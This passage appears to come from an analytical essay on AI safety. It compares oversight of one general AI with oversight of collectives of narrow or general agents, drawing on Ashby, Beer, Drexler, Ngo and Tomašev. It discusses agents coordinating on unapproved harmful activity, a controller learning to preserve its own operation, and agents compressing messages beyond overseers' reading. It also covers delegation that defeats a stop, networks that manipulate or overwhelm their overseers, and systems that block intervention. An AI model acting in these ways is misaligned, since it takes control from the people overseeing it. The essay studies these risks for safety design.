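Errors are especially similar when the members of a collective are copies of one model. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. In the voting model above, with each controller wrong 10% of the time, these correlations mean the majority is wrong 8.6% of the time for copies and 5.8% for different models, compared with 2.8% for independent controllers.

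Nogueira and colleagues found a similar difference when they had programs vote in groups of three. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had been independent, compared with only 27% for programs from the same model. Changing the style of the instructions had little effect.

The problem also affects specialists that never vote. Suppose a builder adapts one base model into separate controllers for heating, water and power. Each still fails 10% of the time, but there is now a 5% chance that a flaw in the base model disables all three. Their other failures are independent. Compared with fully independent controllers, the chance of losing at least one service falls from 27.1% to 19.2%, because failures coincide more often. But the chance of losing all three rises from 0.1% to 5%, which is half the general machine's risk.

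Tieman and Markou warn that the nearly identical agents in such a collective can also fail together. They cite the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

### The case for many models

Shared errors are an argument for building models that differ more. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied groups of AI agents are a better route to major discoveries than one ever-larger model:

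1. Hard problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which these are.
2. A single model searches in the way its design and training favour, so it tends to get stuck in the same places.
3. Models that differ in design or training get stuck in different places, and one can continue where another has stopped.
4. A varied group can therefore find solutions that any single model would miss.

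They add that a varied group is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A group can also include both cautious and bold members, while one researcher would find it hard to be both.

The third premise is the weakest for today's models, since models from different companies share so many errors. Singer and Garzino Demo could reply that these models aren't different enough. They recommend varying the training data and using architectures other than the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. That might work, but the studies of shared errors give little evidence of how well such a mixture would do.

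They are less consistent about using one model in several roles. They reject self-criticism as an independent check because a model's internal critics share the gaps in its training. They say the same of mixture-of-experts models, whose parts train together towards one objective. Yet they claim that giving copies of one model different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's, can bring the benefits of diversity. Different instructions may well produce new ideas, but Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest they do little to make the copies' errors independent.

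The argument is stronger for discovery than for reliability. A research group needs only one member to find the answer, provided the others can recognise it, while a building controller has to choose correctly every time. The argument also supports a collective of broad, different models more than one of narrow specialists, because several members have to work on the same problem.

Experiments suggest that combining different models brings a modest benefit if they are about equally good. In Chen's test, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. When Chen combined models without matching their quality, majority votes did worse on average than the best member. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their responses compress together. Groups of five chosen for diversity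 gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

### Disturbances nobody planned for

A gas leak isn't one of the building's twelve faults, so none of the three specialists has a response to it. A general controller with a plan of the building might work out that it should shut off the gas, but it might also start the generator next to the leak, which could ignite the gas.

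Whether improvising is worth the risk depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose that out of 100 unforeseen faults, a general controller fixes 40, has no effect on 40 and makes 20 worse. It does better than a system that does nothing as long as the average harm is less than twice the average benefit. The harm may well be that small for a strange noise in the pipes, but not for a gas leak. The owner could let the controller improvise where it can easily undo its actions, and have it call a person otherwise.

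A specialist may respond to a new problem with an action meant for a familiar one. If an earthquake cracks a pipe, the water controller may detect only a drop in pressure and run the booster pump, which sends more water into the basement. A fixed set of responses limits what a specialist can do, but it doesn't ensure that the specialist will detect when none of them is suitable.

Disagreement among its members can sometimes alert a collective to trouble that none of them understands. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, and if their results differed, the signals turned red and stopped the trains, which is a reasonable response to many problems that nobody has anticipated. But this works only if the members react differently. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis, because economists shared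 the same assumptions about market stability. Consulting more of those models would not have produced a warning.

The evidence that failures become more alike in unusual conditions is weak. When Nogueira and colleagues tested programs separately on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, their score for how strongly failures coincide rose from 2.04 to 3.39. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score increases with the number of tests. The extra tests alone could have raised it to about 3.0, so the real change is probably small. Edge cases also aren't truly unforeseen, since the specification covers them.

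Changing the form of a task can also expose gaps. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without them, ten questions got no correct answers, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Part of the drop must come from losing the chance to guess, which suggests that some of the group's apparent coverage was luck.

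Narrow systems can lose much of their ability outside the conditions they were trained for. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false and one true claim that both models had accepted, it picked out the false one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. The medical models' weak results on wound photographs fit this pattern, but the general chatbots that beat them had probably seen such photographs before. A general machine's wide training makes fewer situations new to it, but is much less useful for predicting how it will behave in a situation that is new.

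## Human oversight of one general system or many narrow ones

People who oversee an AI system are regulators too. In the building, the controller responds to faults, and the owner responds to the controller by correcting it, restricting it or switching it off. Ashby's law therefore also applies to the owner, with the controller's harmful actions as the disturbances. A wide range of responses helps a controller deal with faults but may make the owner's job harder, because the controller can go wrong in more ways.

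The single controller has 11 wrong repairs for each of the 12 faults, which makes 132 possible mistakes. A specialist that receives a fault from its own domain has only three wrong repairs, so the three specialists can make 12 × 3 = 36 mistakes. But a dispatcher could also send any fault to one of the two wrong specialists, which together have eight repairs, all wrong for that fault. That adds 12 × 8 = 96 mistakes and brings the total back to 132.

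The owner of the three specialists has one advantage, because checking that each alarm goes to the right specialist prevents 96 of the 132 mistakes. The owner of the single controller could get the same benefit from a lock that allows only water repairs in response to water alarms.

### Do overseers have to match everything an AI can do?

Under Ashby's law, people overseeing an AI need different responses only to behaviour that calls for different interventions, so they may be able to control it with fewer responses than it has. An AI that chooses one of ten tools at each of five steps can produce 100,000 sequences of actions. If stopping the AI is an adequate answer to every dangerous sequence, its overseers need only two responses, stopping it and leaving it alone.

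A stop button is enough only if the overseer recognises the danger. Suppose one sequence in a thousand is dangerous, and the overseer stops 99% of the dangerous sequences and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sequences, the overseer stops 99 dangerous ones and misses one, but also stops 999 harmless ones, so about nine stops in ten are unnecessary. Even though the button is simple to build, the overseer may need a detailed understanding of what the AI is doing to know when to press it.

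The overseer must also act in time, which is impossible if the AI can do the damage in one second and a person takes ten to react. Stopping the AI must also be safe. If it controls the power supply of an operating theatre, switching it off may do more harm than its mistake. Once the AI is off, someone has to take over, and a person who takes over the whole job needs all the responses the AI had.

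Stopping one specialised system leaves those in other domains running, so an owner can justify doing it on weaker evidence. In a network of agents, however, the stopped agent's work may continue elsewhere. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that an agent may already have delegated tasks to others, so overseers need to know which tasks those are before they can stop the whole job.

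Even an honest AI might ask more of people than they can manage. One argument for this assumes that the AI reports truthfully and notices every potential problem:

1. The AI asks people to decide whenever it is unsure.
2. As it grows larger and more complex, it has more questions to ask in each hour.
3. People can answer only a limited number of questions in an hour.
4. So people will have to think much faster or give up control.

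If a team can answer 60 questions an hour, an AI that makes 6,000 decisions an hour can refer 1% of them to the team. At 600,000 decisions an hour, it can refer only 0.01%.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because a larger system doesn't always raise more questions. One ruling can settle a class of cases. For example, "Never start the generator while someone is working on the wiring" applies to a thousand buildings as well as to one. People might also be able to describe what they want once, in enough detail that the AI rarely has to ask again. Nobody knows how long that description would be. It might be short if the AI's concepts are close to people's, or it might need as much information as a description of a human brain.

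The argument is more convincing for a system that keeps taking on new kinds of work, since old rulings may not cover the new work. Such a system could be one general machine that moves into new fields or a collective that keeps adding specialists.

### Attenuation and amplification

The management theorist Stafford Beer distinguished two ways to match a manager's variety to that of the operation. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the manager, and amplification increases the variety of the manager's responses. Beer thought that the two sides tend to balance whatever anyone does, and that good design makes the balance cheap and harmless. If an owner has time for ten alarms a month and receives forty, the two sides still balance, but badly, because thirty alarms go unanswered.

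An owner can reduce variety by taking actions away from the AI, for example by denying it access to the company's bank account. The owner can also filter what the AI reports. In Beer's model of an organisation, a problem goes up to the next level only if the level below hasn't solved it within a set time. If the controllers fix 95% of 200 faults in that time, the owner hears about only ten. Filtering is riskier than taking actions away, because the AI can still make the mistakes that the filter hides.

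The reports that do get through must contain enough detail. Beer held that when information passes from one part of an organisation to another, whatever translates it must have at least as much variety as the channel it serves. An owner who sees only a single warning light, for example, can't tell which of twelve faults has occurred.

Overseers can amplify their variety by hiring more people, writing rules that machines apply automatically, or using other AI systems as checkers. Drexler describes how many copies of a system doing similar work can reduce the advice each owner has to give. If 500 situations each require six minutes of human advice the first time they come up, a system learning alone needs 50 hours of advice. If a thousand copies share what they learn, their owners can divide those 50 hours, giving an average of three minutes each. The saving is the same whether the copies are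 general controllers or heating controllers.

AI checkers amplify oversight less than their numbers suggest, because different language models share many of their errors.

### The case for narrow systems

Drexler argues that a set of services with limited jobs gives people more points of control than one opaque agent that modifies itself. Developers can limit the information, memory and computing power each service gets. They can also test each service separately, reuse it once it has proved reliable, and have independent services look for flaws in its work.

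Testing specialists separately can take far fewer tests. Suppose each of the building's twelve faults may be present or absent. Testing the single controller on every combination would take 2¹² = 4,096 tests. Each specialist handles four faults and needs only 2⁴ = 16 tests, or 48 for all three. This saving depends on the domains not affecting one another, so the 48 tests would miss the case where frost and a mains failure together freeze the pipes. A single controller whose software had three independent modules would also need only 48 tests.

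Narrow parts are also easier to replace. If an update makes the water controller worse, the owner can restore last year's version without changing the heating controller. Retraining a general model to fix how it handles water faults may also change how it handles heating faults, so the owner has to test everything again.

Drexler also expects that optimising a component strongly for a limited task will make it safer, because this removes whatever doesn't serve the task. This is plausible for a small program trained from scratch for one task. It is much less plausible for a general language model told to act as a heating controller, because the model keeps its other abilities. Limits on what that model can access are then more important than the task it is assigned.

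An AI system with a narrow job can have broad knowledge. In a 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of a system that knows about history, chemistry and human motives but only translates text. It can still do harm, for example by mistranslating the instructions for a medicine, but its overseers have only one kind of output to check. Drexler accepts that other services, such as self-driving cars, have to be agents. For important decisions, he would have AI systems offer several plans with different trade-offs and let people choose.

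Drexler doesn't think these advantages solve the problem of controlling general AI. Advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, help people with bad intentions and produce more addictive products. He also sees no sharp line between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

Karl von Wendt goes further in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* and recommends doing without general AI:

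1. A general AI that improved itself would be beyond human control, and nobody knows how to make sure it would pursue good goals.
2. Specialised technology has already transformed the world, and its potential in fields such as medicine, energy and transport is far from exhausted.
3. A narrow system such as AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it won't seek power or try to preserve itself.
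4. Developers should therefore concentrate on narrow systems, at least until someone solves the problem of giving a general AI the right goals.

Von Wendt acknowledges that narrow systems might cost more to develop, and he expects that even a network of them would be less capable than a self-improving general AI.

The third premise is reasonable for AlphaFold, which stops once it has made its prediction. But a system can be narrow in its subject and still have long-term goals. A specialist that ran a power grid for years would have to plan ahead. The theorems of Richens and colleagues suggest that it would need an accurate model of its domain, but don't establish whether that model would include the specialist itself. Von Wendt makes an exception for systems trained to seek power or preserve themselves, such as military ones, but a grid controller might learn to protect its own operation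 without such training, because the grid depends on it.

### Pressure to let systems act by themselves

Von Wendt also relies on people to give narrow systems their problems and apply the results. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable. A "tool AI" only supplies information, as a route planner does, and people decide what to do with it, while an "agent AI" acts on its own.

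Branwen's first argument is economic. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of a job's total time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. With h = 0.5, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first they chose most of the moves, but by about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

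The second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to try next. It can also refrain from acting and do whatever a tool does, so Branwen concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That conclusion assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage would be. Language models acquire much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require acting on the world. A tool might therefore have most of an agent's intelligence.

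Drexler responds to the economic argument by saying that strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to choose between plans, and that those in charge won't want to give up their power. The formula supports the first point for rare decisions. Approving each trade may take half the trading time, but an hour spent approving a monthly budget is only about 0.1% of the month. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the spread of agents.

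Branwen was right about the demand for agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it. However, a system can act independently without being general. A self-driving car makes thousands of decisions without asking anyone, but all of them are about driving. Branwen's argument is therefore much stronger against requiring human approval for every action than against limiting which actions a system can take.

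### When the parts interact

Several systems can produce bad results together even when each does what its specification requires. Suppose the heating controller switches on electric heaters on a cold day and overloads a circuit. The power controller disconnects the heaters as non-essential equipment. Once the circuit recovers, the heating controller switches them on again, and the cycle repeats, so the rooms stay cold.

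Drexler acknowledges that combined services could behave unexpectedly, and might even begin to act like an agent nobody designed. He replies that developers can learn which designs cause such behaviour and avoid them, which should be easier than confining a superintelligent agent that modifies itself and works against them. That is probably true, but he compares services with the most dangerous kind of general machine. A fairer comparison would be with a general machine that doesn't modify itself or resist its owners.

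The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Among n services there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, so 10 services have 45 pairs and 100 services have 4,950. Ten times as many services therefore give overseers 110 times as many pairs to consider, and some problems arise only when three or more services interact.

Designers can reduce the number of pairs by restricting which services communicate. If they divide 100 services into ten groups of ten, and the groups communicate only through one gateway each, there are 10 × 45 = 450 pairs within groups and 45 between gateways, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. But the restriction can't prevent interactions through the outside world. The heating and power controllers in the example affect each other through the circuit without ever exchanging a message.

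A single machine with a hundred skills also has 4,950 pairs of skills that could conflict, so dividing the work doesn't create most of these interactions. Division makes them harder to manage if neither specialist has information about what the other is doing. It can also make them easier to study, since overseers can record messages between separate systems more easily than they can interpret activity inside one network.

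### One general AI or a group of them

Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* compares oversight of a single AGI with oversight of a group of AGIs that can together do the same amount of intellectual work. Unlike Drexler's services, each member of the group is general, so the two cases differ only in the number of machines.

A group of systems may be easier to understand than a single AGI because its members need a common language for their messages, while the AGI's modules may develop specialised ways of communicating. Ngo suggests limiting how much data the members can exchange, so that more of their reasoning has to pass through a channel people can follow. A commenter objects that a tight limit would encourage the members to compress their messages until they looked like random noise. A moderate limit might avoid this, but the volume of messages is also a problem. If a hundred agents each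 wrote one 200-word message a minute, they would produce 20,000 words a minute, and it would take 80 people reading 250 words a minute to keep up.

A group is also more flexible, since it can reorganise how its members work together. Ngo expects a single AGI's modules to fit together more rigidly but more efficiently. Flexibility helps the group perform well, but it creates work for overseers, who may test one form of organisation and then find another in use.

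A single AGI is probably easier to give new goals, because developers can retrain it the same way as before. In a group, they may not be able to tell which member's actions led to a good result. A member that starts learning a new skill may also disrupt the others at first, which lowers the group's reward, so the member learns to stop practising the skill.

Ngo is least certain about how strongly each arrangement would pursue goals. A group whose members have different goals may be less single-minded than one AGI. But competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies can.

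Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that it's unclear which arrangement is safer for a given training method. In the comments, Ngo adds that strong goal-directedness is an important part of the main argument for AI risk, so reducing it should reduce the risk, all else being equal. A commenter disagrees, because most AGI designs may be dangerous and the few safe ones may well be agents. Ngo replies that most of the commenter's other arguments for danger haven't yet had enough scrutiny to deserve much confidence. Neither arrangement is clearly better for overseers, because a group may be easier to understand but harder to correct.

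### General ability from a network of agents

Restricting developers to narrow systems may not prevent general AI. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that it could first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are individually less than general but have complementary skills. They give an economic reason to expect this:

1. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper, specialised agents.
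2. Common standards for communication allow these agents to find one another and exchange work.
3. Agents can then pass each task to whichever of them does it best, or divide it up if none can do it alone.
4. With enough different skills, the network can do any task people routinely do, although no single agent can.

People could also be part of the network. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI.

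The first premise depends on prices. If general models become cheap enough, businesses may use copies of one model for everything. Many teams of agents are already built this way. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might still be slightly cheaper, but a small saving may not justify the work of coordinating them.

The change could be hard to notice because tests of individual agents would not reveal it. To detect it, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems in a wide range of subjects that none of their members can solve alone. They think the network's ability might grow gradually or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Under the working rule, an orchestrator that can draw on every agent's responses turns the collective into one general machine, even though no agent has gained a new skill.

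Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agents trade with one another in a market designed for safety. They recommend four layers of protection, because they expect any single measure to fail sometimes.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rules of the market | Controlled access to the outside world, fees for harming others, automatic slowdowns |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it |
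| Monitoring | Trained human overseers, tools for tracing the cause of an accident |
| Outside regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on any one group's power |

The market would be a sandbox, with a boundary between the agents and the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes impermeable sandboxes from permeable ones, and suggests that high-risk industries might require agents to pass tests in a sealed sandbox first. A completely sealed market would be safer, but the agents' work has economic value only if it can affect the outside world.

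Financial incentives would discourage some of the behaviour that human overseers would otherwise have to police. An agent that filled a shared database with duplicate text would pay a high fee, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent would have to put down a deposit before taking a high-risk job, and would lose it if it acted maliciously or negligently. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could otherwise win most of the business. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

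In Beer's terms, limits on what each agent may do attenuate the network's variety. Automatic fees and deposits amplify the overseers' variety, because one rule can apply to millions of transactions. Someone still has to set the right fee, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate data is sometimes useful and that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

One argument is that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents but not the reasoning inside one mind. This is a good argument if most of the important decisions appear in the transactions. But if a few large agents do most of the thinking, their internal reasoning is as hard to inspect as a single AGI's, and regulators can see only what those agents buy and sell.

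The four layers also protect well only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. But their errors are also more alike, and AI systems built on the same model would be poor at checking the agents.

Human approval of important actions would help, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable network could overwhelm or manipulate the people responsible. A company, a government or the network itself might also take control of central enforcement. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their measures as still undeveloped, so their proposal is more a research programme than a working design.

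### Does having many AIs help if none has the right goals?

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AIs are no safer than one if each ends up with its own strange goals and none cares about people. If developers could give one AI in ten the right goals, making many might help, because those AIs could bargain on humanity's behalf. But Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are far from achieving this with current methods.

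If each AI independently had a 10% chance of having good goals, a group of ten would probably include at least one that did. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, even a group of a thousand would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Training them all with the same methods would make their goals less independent, so they could easily all be bad.

Drexler could reply that a translation service only has to translate well, so it doesn't need to care about people. AIs with different goals might also have reasons to expose one another's misconduct, which would help people even if none of the AIs cared about them. But Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of AIs so powerful that they no longer need people. Such AIs might keep one another in check indefinitely and still leave nothing for humanity.

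Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Drexler largely about whether capable systems can remain limited services. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if people want docile tools. Drexler expects a system trained for a limited job to stay focused on it. Both could be right about different systems, since an AI that runs a company needs long-term plans, unlike one that translates text.

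If a system became able to block every intervention, its overseers would have no effective responses left. Dividing its work among a hundred systems wouldn't give them any if each system could also block every intervention.
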